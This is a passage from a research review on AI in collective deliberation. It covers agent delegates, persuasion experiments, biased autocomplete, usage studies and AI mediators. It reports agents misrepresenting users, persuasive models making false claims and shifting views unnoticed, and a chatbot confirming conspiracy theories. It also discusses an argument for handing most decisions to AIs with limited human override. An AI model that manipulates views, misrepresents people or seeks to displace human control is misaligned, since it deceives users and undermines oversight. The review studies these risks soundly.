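In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the models' default views on a topic instead of the user's. They caution that diversity is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since users may really agree. The interview figure is also based on only 33 opinions, which may have come from different kinds of deliberation.

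Few people used the safeguard against misrepresentation. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. A correction mostly updates the agent's notes for the future and leaves its earlier opinions on similar topics unchanged. The more an agent does for its user, the more she has to find and fix. The platform also can't distinguish a user correcting her agent from a user changing her mind.

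Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using data from ten deliberations. The platform's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but they tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy). A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but on average represented the agents less well. The judges disagreed sharply about how well it represented them. One preferred its statement to a standard summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%. Both judges were language models working from agents' notes and opinions, so the comparison can't show which statement the human users would have accepted.

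Habermolt therefore extends participation, but it is unclear whether it also extends deliberation. Low and colleagues acknowledge that people deliberate partly to change their minds, and that agents do most of the exchange on their platform. A user who reads the winning statement may reconsider her view, but nobody yet knows how often this happens. Low and colleagues also warn that inaccurate agents could distort a collective decision while making participation look broad, and that the people they misrepresent might never notice.

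### The case for handing over the decisions

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. Forethought, where he was a visiting scholar, gives his name as Matthew Adelstein. He argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should be AIs that keep reasoning about morality and change their values when they find better arguments. He doesn't want this yet, and sets six conditions:

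| Condition | What he would want to see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour even when the AI has the option to misbehave, or direct evidence of its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and some moral views that people don't already hold |
| No lock-in | Willingness to go on revising its values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he thinks current models lack |
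| Intelligence | Enough for each decision, and immense superiority over humans before it takes on most of them |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, then a period in which people decide with AI advice |

His main argument, like MacAskill's, is that past societies made grave moral errors and it would be suspicious if ours were the first not to. He suggests that people may be making one now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. They may later make a far larger one with digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which could eventually far outnumber humans.

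He also thinks small differences in moral theory could lead us to lose most of the future's value. Totalism, for example, holds that a world is better the more total welfare it contains. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. He suggests that a critical-level theorist's ideal world might have about 1% of the value that a totalist thinks possible, while the totalist's ideal world might be actively bad by the critical-level theorist's standards.

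Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective AIs to find the right moral theory if there is one, and otherwise to agree on a compromise that weights each theory by the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. He guesses that the compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that a world that continued roughly as it is now would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On those guesses, keeping humans in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value. The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that value keeps growing with the number of happy beings, which many people reject.

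Humans could stay in charge and take advice from AI. Bentham's Bulldog objects that giving a novice a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. He also thinks that people would follow AI's advice only where they had little objection, so the errors they were most attached to would remain. Decisions may also come too fast for anyone to review. But the chess comparison assumes that AI has better moral judgment than the people it advises, which is in dispute. Carlsen's wins show that he is the better player, and there is no comparable test of moral judgment.

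Bentham's Bulldog is relaxed about the political form this takes. Forethought lists elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds, and a gradual drift of power to AI as possibilities. He finds extending rights especially promising because it continues the liberal tradition of including those whom earlier generations left out. But anyone who can copy a digital mind can also copy its vote, so whoever has the largest computing budget might win every election. An assembly guards against fake citizens by choosing members by lottery and meeting in person, but neither would help if the copies were real citizens. He would respond by tightly regulating who may create new AIs and barring any that serve the narrow interests of one company or government.

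### Checking an AI's moral reasoning

Users can check the AI helpers themselves. Koralus's approach doesn't require knowing whether the AI's moral views are correct, only whether the user's view holds up under good questions. Enríquez and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure deliberative quality, such as whether people understand opposing perspectives better afterwards. Delegates should be even easier to check, because the people they represent know their own views. On Habermolt, however, few people looked closely enough to correct anything, so this check offered little protection.

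A successor is much harder to check than a partner, because its purpose is to reach conclusions that people wouldn't. Bentham's Bulldog proposes benchmarks, and surveys that ask professional philosophers whether an AI reasons better than the best humans. Once people trust its ability, they could ask it whether objective moral truths exist. But a benchmark needs agreed answers, and philosophers have few. A favorable survey would show that philosophers found the AI's arguments impressive, but a very persuasive system could impress them and still be mistaken. The survey would be least reassuring about the unusual conclusions that supposedly make handing reflection over to AI worthwhile.

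Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI will do philosophy well. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, which makes it hard to avoid the problem of whether AIs can do philosophy well. For example, an AI that runs a large part of the economy will have to treat animals and other AIs in some way, even if no one has asked it to do moral philosophy.

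Good reasoning alone may not be enough, either. An AI might conclude after careful reflection that every agent should look after its own interests and cooperate only with others powerful enough to matter. Even if that conclusion were correct, and the AI had therefore passed every test of philosophical ability, giving it power would be a disaster for humans. His requirement that the AI be aligned is meant to exclude such a system, but it is in some tension with his wish for AIs that follow moral arguments wherever they lead.

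### Conclusions that people did not reach

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would mostly ignore advice to make large sacrifices for wild animals. He treats this as a reason to hand power to AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that people would agree to do so. He expects an AI to be more useful the stranger its likely conclusions are, but stranger conclusions will also make fewer people want it.

He replies that people already leave the future to generations whose values they don't share, and that most would refuse to lock in their own. He adds that rivals might agree to let AI decide because each expects it to prove them right. That could produce an agreement, but at least one rival would be disappointed by the result and would then have a strong reason to contest it. His most practical suggestion is that humans keep control of the solar system while reflective AIs decide what happens in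 the rest of the universe. This is the easiest part of the proposal to accept, probably because it would not interfere with most people's lives.

Some people may not care what the moral truth is. An environmentalist may want to protect forests whatever a superintelligence concludes about their value. Bentham's Bulldog compares her to someone about to drink from a glass without knowing it is poisoned. Both have a reason to stop now, because they would stop if they knew more. But the drinker wants to live both before and after learning about the poison, while the environmentalist would have to change her aims. She can reasonably ask whether someone who no longer cared about forests would still be her.

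He also argues that values will drift in any case unless someone locks them in, so strange conclusions are not a problem specific to AI. This is a good reply to people who want the future to share their opinions, but a weaker one to people who care how opinions change. They may accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them but still want the change to come from the grandchildren's own lives and arguments.

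If power passes to AI early, he would like humans to keep a legal way to take it back, similar to a constitutional convention. People would be most likely to use it when AI told them something they hated, which is when he thinks people most need to be overruled. If they couldn't use it, their only protection would be the AI's willingness to change its mind.

The more modest proposals largely avoid this problem. Koralus's student reaches her own conclusion, and MacAskill's nudges are meant to lead somewhere the user would choose to go. Enríquez and colleagues go further and say that people must do the deliberating for an agreement to bind them. By that standard, a Habermolt statement can inform a decision but can't bind users who have never read it.

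### When many people use the same few models

Shared blind spots can cancel most of the benefit of a group's size. If the errors of *N* people have an average correlation of *r*, their average judgment is about as reliable as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent people. With no correlation, the 96 members of the assembly count as 96 independent people. If a shared chatbot raised the correlation to only 0.1, they would count as about nine. An online forum of 10,000 people with the same correlation would count as about ten, so adding participants would barely improve reliability. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real correlation can't be estimated from Habermolt's similarity scores because they measure something different.

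Enríquez and colleagues take the danger seriously. They cite research showing that language models express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and a finding by Zhu and colleagues that AI summaries under-represent minority views and vary with the order of the comments. They recommend more representative training data and a way for participants to report that a system has misrepresented them. The second remedy resembles the one that most Habermolt users ignored.

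Koralus would let people own their AI systems and choose among competing ones, each drawing on the questions of a different community. He also warns that models trained on the same data give manipulators one large target, as companies that sell influence over ChatGPT's answers have already found. But competition might not have the effect he wants, because people could choose a tutor that never asks them troubling questions. Competing products may also express similar views. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents. A fresh interview on the topic seemed to help more, but it takes the time that delegation was meant to save.

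MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflecting, and that people reflect better when others can push back, so he strongly favours spreading power widely. That view fits poorly with giving billions of people AI advisers with similar drives, even mild ones. A shared habit of considering others would probably do good, but a shared blind spot would be much harder to notice, because few people would have an adviser without it.

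Bentham's Bulldog thinks uniform opinions are no loss if they are true. To guard against a company building its own interests into a successor, he suggests that governments hand over power only when AIs from several companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, agree on a plan. Their agreement would be good evidence if their errors were independent, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, three models would count as only about 1.4 independent ones. He also suggests that investigators check for collusion, but models that learned from the same books can make the same mistake without colluding.

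## How far AI changes people's views, and when that is distortion

People who want AI kept out of deliberation and people who want it brought in disagree partly about how much AI changes what people think. A ban protects assembly members from very little if chatbots barely change anyone's views, but if chatbots change views a lot, even one that only asks questions needs monitoring. Researchers have run large experiments on this since 2023, mostly on political opinions and mostly with one session per person.

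### Conversations that set out to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions, opinions moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

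Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one point. This is somewhat reassuring for people who, like Koralus, fear an AI that steers each person differently, though a model with years of information about someone might use it more effectively.

These results don't show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They later returned after practising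 against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the average AI effect. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for talking to a canvasser.

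The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

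The effect of a single conversation therefore mostly wears off within a year, but an assembly votes sooner. Climate Assembly UK took less than four months from its first weekend to its last. If the pattern from the 2025 experiment held, about two-fifths of the effect of a chatbot conversation in the first month could remain in the second.

Experiments around real elections had similar results. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than studies usually find video advertisements do, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI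 would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not apply to real campaigns.

Hackenburg and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2025, because few people outside a paid survey will sit through a long, detailed political conversation with an AI. That is a good reason to expect smaller effects on the general public, but not in an assembly, whose members have agreed to spend whole weekends on one subject. Suppose that 40 of the 96 citizens drafting an article on AI oppose letting AI systems decide welfare claims. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who began as opponents supported the position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. At those rates, 19 of the 40 would change sides after talking to the AI, and 10 to 14 after talking to a person. The real figures would probably be lower, since members also hear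 from one another and from experts on the other side.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Unlike a chatbot that argues openly, a writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence them while they believe they are expressing their own views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

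*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, covering issues that included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Again, participants' survey answers moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. The figure needs some caution because it comes from a news summary.

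Most participants did not notice the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning participants before or after the writing task did not prevent the shift. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Labeling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw that label believed it.

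Warnings can work when they give people a reason to distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had been told that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. But the model was arguing for the consensus view among economists and had instructions to be truthful, so the warning made people resist an argument that was probably sound. Organisers who rely on disclosure to make AI safe for an assembly might therefore find that a neutral label has no effect and an alarming one makes members reject good information.

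### Opinions on policy and deeper values

Nearly all these experiments measure opinions on policies, and an opinion can change without any change in what a person cares about. For example, one of the 96 citizens might begin by thinking that a human judge must pass every prison sentence. If a chatbot then shows her figures on how often judges make mistakes, her agreement might fall by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. She may care about fairness to prisoners as much as before and have learned something about how to achieve it. Or she may have stopped caring whether a person who is losing his freedom faces another human being. Her rating would fall by the same amount in both cases, but her values would have changed only in the second.

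There is very little evidence about that second kind of change. The autocomplete experiments come close because they covered the death penalty, which is partly a moral question, but a survey answer about it mixes beliefs about deterrence with beliefs about what murderers deserve. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) as showing that AI can change people's moral stance, though the paper's title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests a limited effect. None of the large persuasion experiments followed people long enough, or asked the right questions, to find out whether AI had changed the principles behind their opinions.

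Values are plausibly harder to change than policy opinions, because they rest on many years of experience and on ties to other people. Fourteen minutes of text seems unlikely to overturn them when most of its effect on a policy opinion is gone within ten months. But values also change slowly, through daily contact with parents, colleagues and friends. Consulting a chatbot every day for five years resembles that contact much more than it resembles a conversation in an experiment.

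### People who hand over the judgment

Studies of ordinary use fill part of this gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the danger that a user might come to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to the AI, or let it take over a decision that ought to express her own values. They defined values as guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

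Severe cases of people ceding moral judgment to AI, such as a user who says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If people hold 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative estimate, that rate would mean 10,000 to 100,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three dangers were more common where personal decisions were at stake. They occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

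The users mostly asked for verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the AI often gave one instead of helping them work out what they thought. Few pushed back. Users also approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk at a higher rate than usual, so a company that trains its models on user ratings may be encouraging the behaviour. The finding is awkward for both sides of the argument about exclusion. Some people do surrender moral judgments to AI, but they do so willingly, and mostly in conversations about relationships, which a rule for assemblies would not cover.

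Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found users who had sent messages written by the AI and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They found no demonstrable distortion of anyone's value judgments. However, their method could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed will usually approve of the change. The absence of cases is therefore very weak evidence that no distortion occurred.

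The figures also cover only one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers work for that company. The model's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Asking for a moral opinion isn't a loss of judgment in itself. People ask their friends whether they behaved badly, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone can be healthy.

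### DeliberationBench

AI can change people's views for the better. For instance, conversations with AI have led people to abandon conspiracy theories. Measuring how much AI changes people's views therefore doesn't show whether it distorts them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to determine this by comparing AI's influence with that of a process many people already trust.

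That process is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. For each question, the benchmark compares the average change in the poll with the change that a conversation with an AI produces. If the two tend to go in the same direction, Hewitt and colleagues count that in the AI's favour. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which direction is right.

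The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls with a combined 2,460 participants, covering taxes and benefits, voting reform, climate and energy, and the behaviour of chatbots. It then randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six widely used models. Three-quarters discussed one of these topics with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

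Proposals that gained support among poll participants also tended to gain it among people who talked to an AI, and the association was statistically significant for both US policy (*p* = 0.02) and rules about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). There was no such association among the people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

On the US policy questions, deliberation in the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while AI conversations left it practically unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after AI conversations, although the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but their data don't confirm it. If they are right, an AI could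 move the average opinion in the same direction as an assembly does without anyone being contradicted.

*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* openly assumes that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion, and the benchmark depends on this assumption. Research on how deliberation works offers partial support. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), earlier studies found that statements backed by reasons changed more opinions and that influence in small groups followed networks of respect rather than friendship. But personal stories also mattered, and some of the studies were small, including one with 65 participants.

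Even if the assumption holds, the comparison shows only that people reach similar views. Kroner Dale and colleagues concede that a model might push users in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Someone also has to choose a poll's briefing materials, and if the same expert opinion shaped both those materials and the models' training text, any slant in it would make the polls and the models agree. The researchers therefore don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They would treat a missing or negative association as a warning, and would be especially concerned if a model's influence departed from the polls in a way that benefited its maker.

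### Four tests of distortion

DeliberationBench judges AI's influence by how closely it resembles a trusted process. Other tests look at the influence itself, and each captures something people mean when they say AI has distorted someone's judgment.

**False content.** On this test, AI distorts a view when it uses untrue claims to change it. The 2025 experiments suggest that this happens fairly often. Fact-checking of more than 466,000 claims found 81% of them accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, and in the most persuasive conditions almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not appear to be what persuades people, since a model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. People also fail to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost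 unrelated to the proportion of false claims (*r* = 0.05). Outsiders can apply this test, but it misses deception that uses only true statements, as when a persuader sends only the most favourable of several honest messages.

**Bypassed reasoning.** This test comes closest to the usual definition of manipulation, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe reasoning directly. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people's views changed. People may have weighed each claim and reasonably been persuaded by the evidence, or they may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the best-documented effect in this field might be rational persuasion, manipulation or some of both.

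**Rejection on reflection.** On this view, a change is a distortion if the person would disown it after thinking it over. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret, which is a sign of this. The test respects people's own standards, but it fails in the worst cases. Most of the users whose conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed expressed continued belief rather than regret. The AI's persuasive effect faded over ten months, but people may have forgotten what it told them rather than rejected it, and the influence of human persuaders faded too.

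**A direction chosen by someone else.** By this test, an influence is distorting if an outsider decided in advance where the person should end up. Unlike the persuasion experiments, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had an AI help people reflect before a group discussion. Afterward, 30.1% of them changed their rating of a policy, compared with 17.4% of the control group, but the overall direction of change was no different. The AI seems to have made people more likely to change their opinions without steering them. That is harmless by this test, while a chatbot instructed to promote one position distorts people's views even if all its claims are true.

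The test is too broad as it stands, because barristers and campaigners also start with a conclusion. It also misses unintended influence. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that a company could, with good intentions, make its assistants more soothing in political conversations, and so dampen anger about policing or inequality more in some communities than in others. The company would have changed people's views without choosing a political direction for them. Outsiders currently have little way of knowing when companies make such changes to their assistants.

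### The biased autocomplete under each test

The experiments with biased writing assistants show that the tests can give very different results. Under the false-content test, there is little to object to. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable, and an argument against the death penalty isn't false just because an AI offered it to someone who was undecided.

The tool does worse on the bypassed-reasoning test. If people had weighed the arguments in the suggestions, ready-made arguments should have worked about as well, but they had a weaker effect. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased views themselves, since people tend to adopt positions they have put into words. Many people also think by writing, so participants may have engaged with the arguments more deeply, but this is harder to believe because most of them didn't notice the bias.

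The reflection test is inconclusive. Participants who learned about the bias after writing kept their new opinions. They may have reflected and decided that the AI was right, or a brief notice at the end of a survey may not have prompted much reflection. A better experiment would have people discuss the issue for a day with others who disagreed, then measure their opinions again.

By the fourth test this was distortion, because the researchers had chosen which side the AI favored. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But a commercial assistant could pick up the same bias accidentally from its training data. It would then pass the test, and although responsibility would differ, it would affect a member writing her opening remarks for an assembly just as much.

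The strongest argument that the experimental assistant distorted people's views combines two of the tests. Someone else had chosen the conclusion, and people reached it in a way that depended little on whether the arguments were good. Ordinary advocacy is usually acceptable because it meets only the first test. A barrister has also chosen her conclusion, but the jury knows whose side she is on and can weigh what she says. An assembly that barred AI from drafting but still heard openly partisan witnesses would be applying much the same standard.

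### What this implies about far more persuasive AI

Many arguments for AI-free spaces concern future systems that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Existing experiments do not show that such a system is close. The AI's advantage over experts in 2026 seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the models they tested up to May 2026 argued about as well as the best people available and showed no sign of persuading people in ways no human could. People can also read and absorb only so much, which limits what further speed could add.

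More computing power alone is unlikely to make AI much more persuasive either. The 2025 experiments imply that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest ones tested would gain about 1.6 points of persuasiveness, and one trained with a hundred times as much would gain about 3.2. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A company could therefore make its models noticeably more persuasive without building bigger ones, and perhaps without intending to.

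Extending these trends to superintelligence would be guesswork. The models in the experiments span a limited range of ability, so we can't use a straight line fitted to them to predict how persuasive a system would be if it understood people far better than they understand themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but no experiment has located them. An AI beating the world's best debaters isn't evidence of such a limit, because debaters are only the best persuaders anyone has been able to recruit.

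Participants mostly talked by text with an unfamiliar AI, and nobody knows whether the effects of frequent conversations accumulate or whether people grow resistant. We therefore can't estimate a daily companion's effect by multiplying the 1.9 points that remained after several months. Participants also faced the persuader without help. Christiano expects people to have AI systems that read messages first and warn them about manipulation. Researchers could use present models to test whether such a system would cancel the persuader's advantage.

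## What deliberation loses when AI is excluded

Researchers have measured several kinds of help that AI could give an assembly, but they have mostly compared people who had AI with people who had nothing. An AI-free assembly would still have facilitators, experts and interpreters, so its members would lose only the help AI could give beyond what these staff could provide. That loss is small for some kinds of help and very large for others.

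### Common ground

The best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator that critics fault for treating agreement as the goal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts statements from the members' written opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those predictions as votes in a simulated election. The members see the leading drafts and rank them, and each privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

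The voting rule prevents a draft from winning merely because near-identical rivals split the vote. The system deals with each member separately, which mediators call caucus mediation.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write the group's statement. These human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their version. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were members of the public and had no chance to revise after criticism, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced professional.

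The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the gain equals one such move in every five discussions. Unanimous groups also became more common, rising from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of three sets of participants. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge.

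These gains may come from the procedure rather than the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. If that holds up, an assembly could get much of the benefit by having a person collect written opinions, draft a statement and revise it after criticism. The AI would still be faster, because it wrote statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

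Any mediator might underrepresent dissent. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the AI mediator's first statements gave minority opinions almost the same weight. After the group's criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. This suggests that, at least in groups of five, the system does not simply write up the majority view.

The team then ran a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population, in three weekly one-hour sessions without expert witnesses. Views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which groups moved, but with about 125 group results, the test could easily have missed a modest link.

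No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a reply by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants trusted the system because they thought it was objective and overlooked its designers' choices. This is possible, since participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and it would mean that the 56% partly measures AI's reputation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's more basic objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. That is a good answer for an assembly's report, but it is less useful for a constitutional article, which must either require a human judge or not.

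Tessler, Evans and other researchers, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, later assessed the system in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (August 2025, reissued January 2026). They acknowledge that the system does not check facts, that it assumes people state their opinions sincerely, and that nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real. A member who learned how the system works might exaggerate her view to pull the statement towards it. They also say that people who never meet may not build the trust that helps a policy survive after it is agreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the same point and argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

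For the 96 citizens drafting an article on AI, the loss seems modest. They have facilitators and six weekends, and the published comparison doesn't show that the machine would outperform either. The loss grows with the size of the group. Tessler, Evans and their co-authors describe 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables, with the system finding common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, then across the clusters. They warn that statements acceptable to so many people may be short and bland, and nobody has shown that the process works. But no human mediator could read 1,000 opinions in an evening, so deliberation loses the most from excluding AI at this scale.

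### Pooling what members know

People in a group often know more together than any of them knows alone, yet they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can correct this. In the study, 138 groups of three met in an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each person privately received two more. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing what its members knew.

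Some groups had an AI facilitator that followed the conversation and could summarize it, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in the other. It had no information about the candidates, so it could not reveal the answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with either version.

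That is a large gain, but some of it may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were far more likely to be unanimous. Groups did as well when the AI wrote to members privately as when it wrote to the whole group, but only the whole-group messages significantly increased the number of private facts members shared about the best candidate. Groups shared 1.7 of these facts on average without the AI, 1.9 when it wrote to members privately and 2.3 when it wrote to the whole group.

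Córdova and colleagues compared AI facilitation with no facilitation because most groups don't have a facilitator. In an assembly, however, a trained person at each table already prompts quiet members and sums up, so the experiment shows the value of facilitation more than what is lost by excluding AI from an assembly. Direct comparisons between AI and human facilitators are rare. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform, whose participants rated discussions with its automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) points out that other comparisons have mostly covered single remarks by a facilitator, rigid turn-taking or specialised disputes, not open discussion that ends in a decision.

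Hiring tasks also have a right answer. The 96 members need to pool facts about how often welfare systems make mistakes, and the experiment is relevant to that task. But they must also decide whether a prisoner is owed a human judge, and no member privately holds a fact that would settle that question.

### Correcting false beliefs

Some members will arrive with false beliefs that an expert addressing the whole group can't correct, because each believer has her own evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and a language model responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined a sample of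 the model's claims judged nearly all of them true.

Other models have been much less accurate. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about one in five checked claims was inaccurate. The difference probably depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model. A model rebutting a well-documented falsehood can draw on many published corrections, whereas one instructed to win an argument about tax may be more likely to use a doubtful figure.

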